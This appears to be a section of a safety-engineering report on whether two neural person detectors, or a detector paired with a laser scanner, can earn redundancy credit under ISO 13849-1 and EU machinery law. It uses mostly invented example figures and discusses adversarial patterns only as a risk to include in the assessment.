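Other causes remain. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults and conditions that degrade cameras, lidars and radars. The table shows those most relevant to a factory.

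| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | Affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Fog or mist | Affected | Affected | Largely unaffected |
| Dust or smoke in the air | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Dirt on the protective cover | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Vibration that shifts the sensor | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Wrong time stamps | Affected | Affected | Affected |

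Grinding dust could therefore weaken all three at once. The classification gives no failure rates, so an assessor cannot calculate a conditional miss rate from it, but it is a useful list of conditions for the paired test.

A new sensor can also create faults. Possenti and colleagues note that lidar lasers can permanently damage a camera's pixels. They also warn that faults can combine. For example, a small crack in a lens lets in moisture, and automatic fault detection may miss the resulting distortion because it looks like ordinary variation in the scene.

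If the manufacturer merges camera and lidar data before detection, both channels depend on one program. Merging can also hide a weak sensor by compensating for it. A lidar could slowly lose range while the combined output still looked good, until the first dim evening, when the camera would also perform poorly. The manufacturer can avoid this by giving each sensor in the robot cell its own detector and its own path to the contactors.

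Two sensors can share calibration and labels even when their data stay separate. If a technician aligns the camera and the lidar using the same floor marks, and the marks are off by half a metre, both channels would place an approaching person half a metre too far from the robot. If developers label the lidar data by copying boxes from the camera images, anyone the annotators could not see in the images will also be missing from the lidar labels.

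Mounting position limits how much a second channel can reduce misses, however the detectors are trained. Suppose a steel cabinet hides 20 per cent of the people whom camera A misses. A lidar mounted beside the camera cannot detect them either, so the conditional miss rate is at least 20 per cent and the second channel reduces misses by a factor of five at most. Moving the lidar to the opposite wall could remove that limit but would require a longer cable. This fits the evidence from Gottschalk and colleagues that widely different views reduced shared errors more than special training did.

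Deliberate concealment also remains possible. A worker who walks behind a large board is hidden from a camera, a lidar and a thermal camera, with no need for an optimised pattern. Someone could also print a pattern on material that reflects little laser light, since Possenti and colleagues list such material as a cause of missing lidar returns. Using different sensors makes an attack harder to prepare, but the assessor still has to test the detectors with objects meant to defeat both channels.

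Retraining can undo the benefit here too. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a retrained camera network may stop detecting a class of objects that the lidar misses, although they had not studied this combination.

### A channel that does not recognise people

The strongest option is a second channel that does not need to recognize people, such as a safety laser scanner. The scanner sweeps a beam across a plane, often at shin height, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. It triggers a stop if any object enters a programmed area, whether that is a kneeling worker, someone in a patterned jacket or a trolley.

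The scanner uses no training images, so gaps in image labels cannot affect it. Unlike a trained network, it also has a written specification, in which the supplier states the smallest and darkest object it will detect. An assessor can check this by holding a test rod in the protected area.

If the scanner alone achieves the required performance level for the whole safety function, the neural detector may need no redundancy credit. The detector can still add protection, for example by stopping the robot when someone leans over the scanner's plane. Its misses do not weaken the safety claim as long as the scanner's stop signal does not pass through the detector's computer and the detector cannot switch the scanner off or shrink its protected area.

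The last condition will come under pressure, because a scanner also stops the robot for every trolley. The manufacturer may want the neural detector to keep the robot running when the object is not a person. The robot would then stop only if the scanner reported an object and the detector reported a person:

P(no stop) = pD + pS − P(both miss)

Here pD and pS are the miss rates of the detector and the scanner. The combined miss rate can never be lower than the larger of the two. If the detector misses one approach in 1,000, the combination misses at least one in 1,000, however good the scanner is. The neural detector is therefore essential to safety, even though the arrangement looks redundant.

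The scanner has blind spots too. It cannot detect an arm that reaches over its plane or a person behind a solid obstacle, and it protects too little floor if someone programs the area wrongly. If people can reach the robot over the plane, the scanner does not cover the whole safety function, and the manufacturer needs either another protective device or evidence that the neural detector detects people who approach that way.

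An experimental golf cart shows why even a simple second channel needs to be tested as installed. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a lidar monitor meant to cover the blind spot of the cart's cameras. In the laboratory, the monitor sometimes missed an obstacle in the blind spot or measured its distance badly, a problem that had not appeared in simulation. After they moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, the cart stopped, but much later than it should have according to the lidar data. The cart was a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts, so its faults do not show how often a certified scanner fails.

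### What comparing the channels can reveal

Comparing the two channels' outputs can reveal a frozen camera but not a miss shared by both detectors, because their outputs then agree. A coverage figure can therefore be misleading. In the invented test of 4,000 difficult approaches, exactly one detector missed the person in 260 approaches, and both did in 90. Comparison revealed a miss in 260 of these 350 approaches, or 74 per cent, which is above the 60 per cent at which ISO 13849-1 begins to recognise diagnostic coverage. But the robot already stopped in all 260, because the other detector had reported the person, and comparison revealed none of the 90 shared misses, in which the robot did not stop.

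A manufacturer might also try to estimate the number of shared misses from the controller's log of disagreements. If the detectors' misses were independent, the estimate would be

(missed only by A × missed only by B) / reported by both = 110 × 150 / 3,650 ≈ 4.5

The true number is 90, or 20 times as many, so the log cannot replace a separate record of who entered.

The log is still useful for finding one detector's weaknesses and for noticing a change in the factory. But a fall in disagreements may mean either that both detectors have improved or that developers have retrained B on A's labels and the two now miss the same people.

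The controller's response to disagreement also matters. Wen and colleagues tested driving software that accepts a detection only if a majority of the networks agree on the label and place nearly the same box around the object. Without a majority, the software produces no output and the car keeps its current speed and acceleration. In a robot cell with two detectors, such a rule would let the robot continue whenever only one detector reported a person.

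### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes

Comparing the two detectors' outputs cannot reveal a person whom both miss, so the manufacturer could add a monitor that stops the robot when the picture does not resemble the training images. Such a monitor might detect smoke, a dirty lens or a new kind of protective suit. If it flagged 40 per cent of the detectors' shared misses in time, the number of undetected people in the invented factory would fall from 78 to 47 per 100,000 approaches.

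The monitor's benefit depends on whether dangerous scenes look unusual. A picture of a worker almost hidden behind a pallet shows mostly familiar objects, so the monitor may not flag it. The monitor also uses the same camera as a detector, and often the same training images. The paired test should therefore record which shared misses the monitor flags, because its score on obviously strange pictures is a poor guide to how well it catches those misses.

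Crafted patterns are harder to handle because an attacker can optimise them against the monitor too. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several defences, including a combination of detectors for crafted inputs, against attackers who knew how the defences worked. The attacks defeated all of them, and combining defences added little protection.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a less absolute conclusion for patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of attack on 11 object detectors. Attacks adapted to the defences still substantially bypassed them, but some defences, such as those based on properties that all patches share, held up relatively well. They also found that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor guide to its value. The object detector's performance on the attacked object is a better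 guide, so an assessor should count missed people rather than located patches.

Monitors also raise false warnings. Wen and colleagues say that current tools for checking input data raise many of them and need manual adjustment. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will raise about 29 false warnings in an eight-hour shift. If each one stopped the robot, factory staff would soon ask for the monitor to be made less sensitive.

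### The cost in false stops

Making the detectors fail on different inputs can reduce shared misses but increase downtime, because a false alarm from either detector stops the robot. If each detector causes three false stops a shift, the pair causes between three and six. The total is three if the same objects, such as a hanging coat, always fool both detectors, and six if their false alarms never coincide.

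The simplest remedy is to require several reports in a row before stopping. Bloomfield and colleagues found that the golf cart sometimes classified an obstacle at a safe distance as too close, and a single such error brought it to a complete stop. They proposed making it brake only after several consecutive signals. In the robot cell, waiting for three reports instead of one at ten pictures a second delays the stop by 0.2 seconds. A person moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.4 metres in that time, so the protected area has to extend that much further.

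Raising the score threshold is another remedy, but it makes each detector miss more people. To judge the second detector fairly, the manufacturer should compare arrangements that cause the same number of false stops. The false-stop figures below and the miss rate at the lower threshold are invented.

| Arrangement | False stops per shift | Missed people per 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, threshold 0.5 | 3 | 285 |
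| A alone, threshold 0.4 | 6 | 160 |
| A and B, threshold 0.5 | 6 | 78 |

Adding B reduces misses by a factor of 3.7 compared with A alone at its original threshold. But the manufacturer could instead have lowered A's threshold and accepted the same six false stops, and compared with that option, adding B reduces misses by only a factor of 2. After any such adjustment, the manufacturer has to repeat the paired test at the final thresholds.

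If the robot stops six times a shift because a detector mistakes a coat for a person, workers also have a reason to look for ways to keep it running, such as wearing a jacket that both detectors miss.

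## Deciding how much credit to give

The robot cell's manufacturer is choosing between three designs, and an assessor has to decide how much credit to give the second channel in each. The first design runs two networks on images from one camera. The second gives each network its own camera, as in the cell described so far. The third keeps detector A and replaces detector B with a safety laser scanner, which contains no trained network. Each network misses one approach in 1,000, and people approach the robot ten times an hour around the clock. These rates and the conditional miss rates below are invented.

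### What each conditional miss rate is worth

| Conditional miss rate | Shared misses per million approaches | Gain over one network | Average time between shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent misses) | 1 | 1,000 | 11 years |
| 2% | 20 | 50 | 7 months |
| 30% | 300 | 3.3 | 2 weeks |
| 100% | 1,000 | None | 4 days |

PL d allows one dangerous failure in 114 years, and even independent networks would fail ten times too often. The assessor therefore has to decide how much the second channel reduces missed people and, separately, whether the remaining misses are few enough. At a conditional miss rate of 2 per cent, the pair stays within the PL d limit only if each network misses no more than one approach in 200,000. At 30 per cent, each can miss no more than one in about 3 million.

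Those figures also rest on the assumption that missed people can account for the whole PL d limit. The cell's hardware already uses 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the permitted 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. If the assessor sets one limit for hardware failures and missed people together, the pair may miss only one approach in about 15 million. For automated driving, Gottschalk and colleagues suggest allotting between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk to perception errors, since other things go wrong too. For the cell, that would mean one shared miss in 20 million to 100 million approaches.

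Larger gains also take more testing to prove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the conditional miss rate is at most 2 per cent, the manufacturer needs 150 cases in which A missed a person, and B must have reported the person in all of them. If A misses one person in 1,000, that takes 150,000 approaches, or about 20 months in one cell. Proving a gain of 1,000 would take 3 million approaches, or 34 years.

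### Two networks on one camera

This design does not meet Category 3, however rarely the two networks miss people, because both rely on the same camera. If the camera freezes on an image of an empty floor, both networks detect no one and the robot keeps moving. Category 3 does not permit a single fault to defeat the safety function. The design is at best Category 2, a single channel with automatic tests.

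Comparing the two networks' outputs does not reveal a frozen picture, because both networks receive the same one. If the camera causes a third of the dangerous failures in a channel with an MTTFD of 30 years, it fails dangerously 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Unless other tests detect about a quarter of those failures, the camera's failure rate alone exceeds the PL d limit.

The second network may still detect some people whom the first misses. If the conditional miss rate with two side-by-side cameras is 30 per cent, and the second viewpoint removes a tenth of the shared misses, the rate with one camera would be about 33 per cent, so the second camera lowers it by about 3 percentage points. The manufacturer can present this as an improvement to a single channel, but it earns no redundancy credit.

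### Two networks on two cameras

Each network has its own camera, computer and contactor, so the cell gets the same hardware credit as before. To estimate how often both detectors miss the same person, suppose the manufacturer records 200,000 approaches with the factory's normal mix of postures and lighting. Ten identical cells could record that many in under three months. Detector A misses 200 people and detector B misses 60 of those, so B's conditional miss rate, given a miss by A, is 30 per cent.

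The assessor should not credit the full gain of 3.3, because another sample of 200 misses might have given a different result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the conditional miss rate runs from 24 to 37 per cent, and at the upper end the gain is 2.7.

A gain of 2.7 is useful because it reduces missed detections from one every four days to about one every eleven days. That is still far too often for a robot that could seriously injure someone, so the cell needs another protective measure however much credit the assessor gives.

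### One network and a laser scanner

The scanner stops the robot for anything that crosses its plane, so it detects the kneeling worker whom both networks would miss. Suppose that in 2 per cent of approaches, people lean or reach over the plane without crossing it. Only the network can detect these people, and it misses one in 1,000. Together, the scanner and the network then miss 20 people per million approaches, one-fiftieth as many as the network alone.

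Even so, the pair would miss someone about once every seven months, always by the route over the scanning plane. If the manufacturer closes that route with a barrier or a second scanner, the scanners cover the whole safety function and their own performance level applies. A scanner rated PL d can then support a PL d claim without the network.

Manufacturers have a reason to resist this solution. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS note in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. Letting the network overrule the scanner would reduce stops but also remove the credit, because the robot would not stop for anyone the network misses.

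### Adding crafted patterns

None of these gains covers a person wearing an adversarial patch, so the assessor adds the shared misses that patterns cause as a separate term:

shared misses per approach ≈ p·c + q·T

The first term is the ordinary shared miss rate, which is detector A's miss rate p times the conditional miss rate c. In the second term, q is the share of approaches in which someone wears a pattern that can fool both channels, and T is the share of those approaches that both channels miss.

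If T is 0.5, close to the result for the joint pattern in the invented test, q must stay below two in a million to keep the second term under one in a million. A worker who wears the jacket for one shift could make 80 approaches in it. Such a shift could happen only about once in 450 years without q exceeding its limit.

The pattern term matters more when the two networks share fewer ordinary misses. If they share 300 per million approaches, patterns double the total only if someone wears one in about 1 of every 1,700 approaches. If the networks are independent, patterns worn in two approaches per million would double it.

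Nobody can measure q in advance. If a year of recordings from one cell shows no such pattern in 87,600 approaches, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on q is 34 in a million, which still allows 17 shared misses per million. Showing that q is below two in a million would take about 17 years, and a video explaining how to keep the robot running could invalidate the result.

The manufacturer has more control over T. With the scanner, a patterned jacket matters only when the wearer reaches over the scanner's plane. If people again do this in 2 per cent of approaches, and the network misses 90 per cent of people wearing the pattern, T falls to 0.018. The permitted share of approaches with a pattern then rises from one in 500,000 to about one in 18,000. If nobody can reach over the plane, the jacket does not affect whether the scanner detects them.

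### Whether crafted patterns belong in a safety assessment

ISO 13849-1 does not give designers permission to set q to zero on the grounds that crafted patterns are a security problem. Its scope partly supports leaving these patterns out, because the standard provides no specific measures for physical or digital security. But according to a note in the scope, security issues can affect safety functions. Designers therefore have to look elsewhere for security measures, and the note refers them to two technical reports, ISO/TR 22100-4 and IEC/TR 63074.

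European law gives stronger grounds for including them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will on 20 January 2027 replace the Machinery Directive. It requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. Manufacturers must design the machine to prevent abnormal use where such use would create a risk.

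A worker who is tired of false stops might tape over a sensor or wear a patterned jacket that keeps the robot running. The motive is easy to predict, but the use of such a jacket is harder to predict, because someone first has to optimise a pattern against these detectors and print it. Once a working pattern is public, that difficulty mostly disappears, since the next worker needs only a printer.

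A shirt with a bold print could in principle resemble a crafted pattern by chance, but this is a weaker reason to include crafted patterns, because random patterns did no more harm than plain grey in the published tests. Ordinary prints therefore belong with the natural hard inputs, and the paired test covers them if the people in it dress as workers and visitors do.

The Regulation also deals with deliberate attacks in two places, which differ in scope. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, on protection against corruption, covers connected devices, hardware that transmits signals or data, and the software and data that matter for safety. A jacket with a printed pattern alters none of these. The coming European standard on the subject, EN 50742, has reached its final draft, IBF Solutions reports. Its scope is similar, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, ISS's *naSRPS EN 50742:2025*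 (2025), so a manufacturer who complies with it will probably not have dealt with printed patterns.

Section 1.2.1(a) is broader and requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. A pattern in front of the camera is an external influence, and a colleague who hands someone a patterned jacket as a prank or to cause harm may count as a third party. The Regulation does not define that term, and it requires only what is appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Decisions could therefore reasonably differ between a locked production hall with 12 trained employees and a warehouse that admits delivery drivers all day.

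Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists technical redundancy as a way to achieve robustness against errors and faults. It covers adversarial examples in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity, among the vulnerabilities that developers have to address where appropriate. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also separates crafted inputs from natural changes in the data. A manufacturer therefore cannot claim that the law accepts a second network, installed for robustness, as protection against crafted inputs.

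Machinery no longer has to meet that article directly. In July 2026, the European Union moved the technical duties for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act and instructed the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI concerned. Until the new requirements apply, section 1.2.1(a) is the closest rule for a printed pattern that fools the detectors.

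On balance, crafted patterns belong in the cell's risk assessment, as foreseeable misuse and a possible malicious act, rather than in the gain that the assessor credits to detector B. That gain comes from measured misses, while q is a guess about people's intentions. If the manufacturer cannot limit q or T, the claim has to state that it excludes such patterns, and the risk assessment has to name another measure that protects the wearer.

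### European rules for learned safety components

Annex I, Part A of the Machinery Regulation lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products under EU law, has to examine these systems. If the system is built into a machine, the notified body examines only the system and not the rest of the machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). For the robot cell, it would examine the detectors and the safety function they perform, but not the gripper.

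It is unclear whether a network with frozen weights is "self-evolving". The certification company Intertek (2025) holds that the evolution happens during training and shows in operation, and that most pre-trained networks therefore fall under the rule even if nobody changes them after installation. In the ordinary sense of the words, detectors A and B would not be self-evolving, since they will behave next year exactly as they do today.

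The Commission's guidance may settle the matter, but it is unfinished and will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, reports that national and industry experts endorsed a chapter on corruption on 5 November, but that the editors had not yet fully agreed the text on AI-based safety functions. Under the narrow reading, detectors sold as separate safety components would probably fall under Part B, which lists protective devices that detect people and has its own assessment procedures. A manufacturer who plans for Part A is covered under either reading.

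However the Regulation is interpreted, it requires that errors in the logic of the cell's control system not lead to hazardous situations. No neural detector could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, because every detector misses some people. The general principles of Annex III allow for objectives that the state of the art cannot reach, but manufacturers must then come as close to them as possible. If a laser scanner would detect the people whom both networks miss, a manufacturer will find it hard to argue that those misses were unavoidable.

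The European Union also requires the machine to identify its installed safety software and to keep a log of new versions for five years after each upload. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for one year. An assessor can use these records to check that the installed networks are the ones the manufacturer tested.

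### What certified products claim

Several companies now sell certified sensors that detect people. Some companies state a safety integrity level (SIL), the grade used in IEC 61508, for their sensors. For functions in frequent use, SIL 1 covers the same failure rates as PL b and c, and SIL 2 the same as PL d.

| Product | How it detects people | Stated certification |
|---|---|---|
| Invanta safety sensor | Camera with AI | SIL 1 |
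| Sick safeVisionary2 | Camera that measures distance by timing reflected light | PL c |
| Sonair ADAR One | Three-dimensional ultrasound | SIL 2 and PL d |
| LUIS EDGE AI | Camera with AI | German test principles GS-BAU-70 |

The closest example to the robot cell is a sensor from the Czech company Invanta, which stops a machine when it detects someone in a critical zone. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) describes it as the first certified camera sensor of its kind. If SIL 1 covered failures to detect people, and people approached ten times an hour, the sensor could miss at most one approach in a million. But a certificate may cover only hardware failures and the software development process, so a buyer should ask which failures Invanta counted.

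The other two levels belong to sensors that measure distance. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports PL c for the camera from the German company Sick. Motion and Mechatronics' *Robot Safety is Now 3D* (2026) reports SIL 2 and PL d for Sonair's sensor, for detecting both people and objects. A sensor does not have to recognise people if it may stop the robot for any object, as a laser scanner does. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* mentions an agreement to use Sonair's sensor around palletising robots, so the third design need not rely on a laser scanner.

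These levels apply to each sensor as a whole. A buyer cannot tell from "PL d" whether the sensor has two channels, or how often both would miss the same person. So none of the four certifications is a precedent for crediting two neural networks as independent. Installing two Invanta sensors would not set such a precedent either, since both would presumably run the same network.

Some cameras are certified for a less demanding task. The German company LUIS advertises *The world's first safe AI camera*, which warns drivers about people near the vehicle. LUIS states no PL or SIL for this camera and describes braking the vehicle as a future aim. LUIS says its related EDGE AI camera is certified under GS-BAU-70, which covers assistance systems on machines and commercial vehicles.

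A companion document from the test body DGUV Test, *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), requires a test person to stand or kneel in at least 20 open positions, and to stand upright in at least 10 more where a covering hides about a third of the body. The person takes each position with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. The system must detect the person and give a warning every time.

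That makes at least 60 trials. Even if they were a random sample of real approaches, 60 detections in a row would show only that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. DGUV Test also excludes heavy dust, fog and smoke, and nobody kneels behind the covering, so the test does not include the case of the worker behind the pallet. The test is a sensible check on a device that warns a driver at the controls, but passing it with two different cameras would add almost nothing to the case for redundancy credit.

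### The decision

The assessor can now place each design in one of three rows. Credit here is for the complete function of stopping the robot when a person enters.

| Credit | Evidence | What the manufacturer may claim | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Hardware meets Category 3, and a non-learned channel meets the required PL for every route into the protected area | The required PL for the whole function | Network and scanner, with the route over the plane closed |
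| Limited | Hardware meets Category 3, and a paired test of the installed versions gives a confidence limit for the conditional miss rate | Category 3 for hardware faults, and a measured reduction in missed people | Two networks on two cameras |
| None | Both networks depend on one camera, or nobody has tested them on the same people | The performance of the better network alone | Two networks on one camera |

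Two networks could move into the first row if the manufacturer tested the pair directly against the target. For PL d, the manufacturer would need 30 million representative approaches without a shared miss, and a convincing reason why nobody will wear a pattern that defeats both networks. A company with thousands of identical cells could perhaps collect the approaches, but it is harder to show that nobody will wear such a pattern.

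Separate training, different architectures, 75 points on the common-cause checklist and a low transfer rate are reasons to expect a paired test to go well, but even together they do not justify limited credit.

For the second design, a defensible claim could read as follows:

The cell's two channels tolerate any single hardware fault, as Category 3 requires. In 200,000 approaches with the factory's normal mix of postures, clothing and lighting, detector A (version 3.1) missed 200 people, and detector B (version 2.4) also missed 60 of them. With 95 per cent confidence, adding B reduces the number of missed people by a factor of at least 2.7. This factor does not apply to people wearing patterns designed to defeat the detectors. The manufacturer claims no performance level for detecting people with A and B.

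The last sentence prevents a common misunderstanding. A buyer who reads "Category 3, PL d" on a data sheet will assume that the robot stops for people with that reliability, but the calculation may cover only failures of cameras, computers and contactors. Calling the pair "diverse and redundant, with a β of 2 per cent" can lead to the same mistake.

### Events that end the claim

The claim for redundancy credit applies to two particular networks in one particular place, so it no longer holds if either network or the place changes. The manufacturer's instructions should list the events that count as such a change and the tests required after each.

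| Event | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain or replace either network | Repeat the paired test and the search for patterns with both networks |
| Someone changes a score threshold or the number of reports needed to stop | Recalculate from the recordings, or repeat the paired test |
| Someone moves a camera, or new equipment blocks its view | Repeat the paired test for the affected routes |
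| The factory changes its workwear, lighting or tasks | Test the new conditions and recalculate the mix of approaches |
| Anyone finds a pattern that hides people from both detectors | Reassess the risk at once and add another protective measure if necessary |
| One channel fails | Stop the robot until the repair |

Retraining deserves the most attention because it can look harmless. For a modified product, DGUV Test examines only the differences from the version it tested before. That is enough for a new housing or cable, but if developers retrain detector A, the unchanged detector B has to go through the test again too.

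The manufacturer also cannot rely on the European Union's definition of "substantial modification" to decide when a new test is due. A change meets that definition only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A planned software update falls outside the definition even if it doubles the number of shared misses. After the update, the versions in the software log will no longer match those in the claim, and the gain of 2.7 lapses until someone runs both detectors on the same people again.
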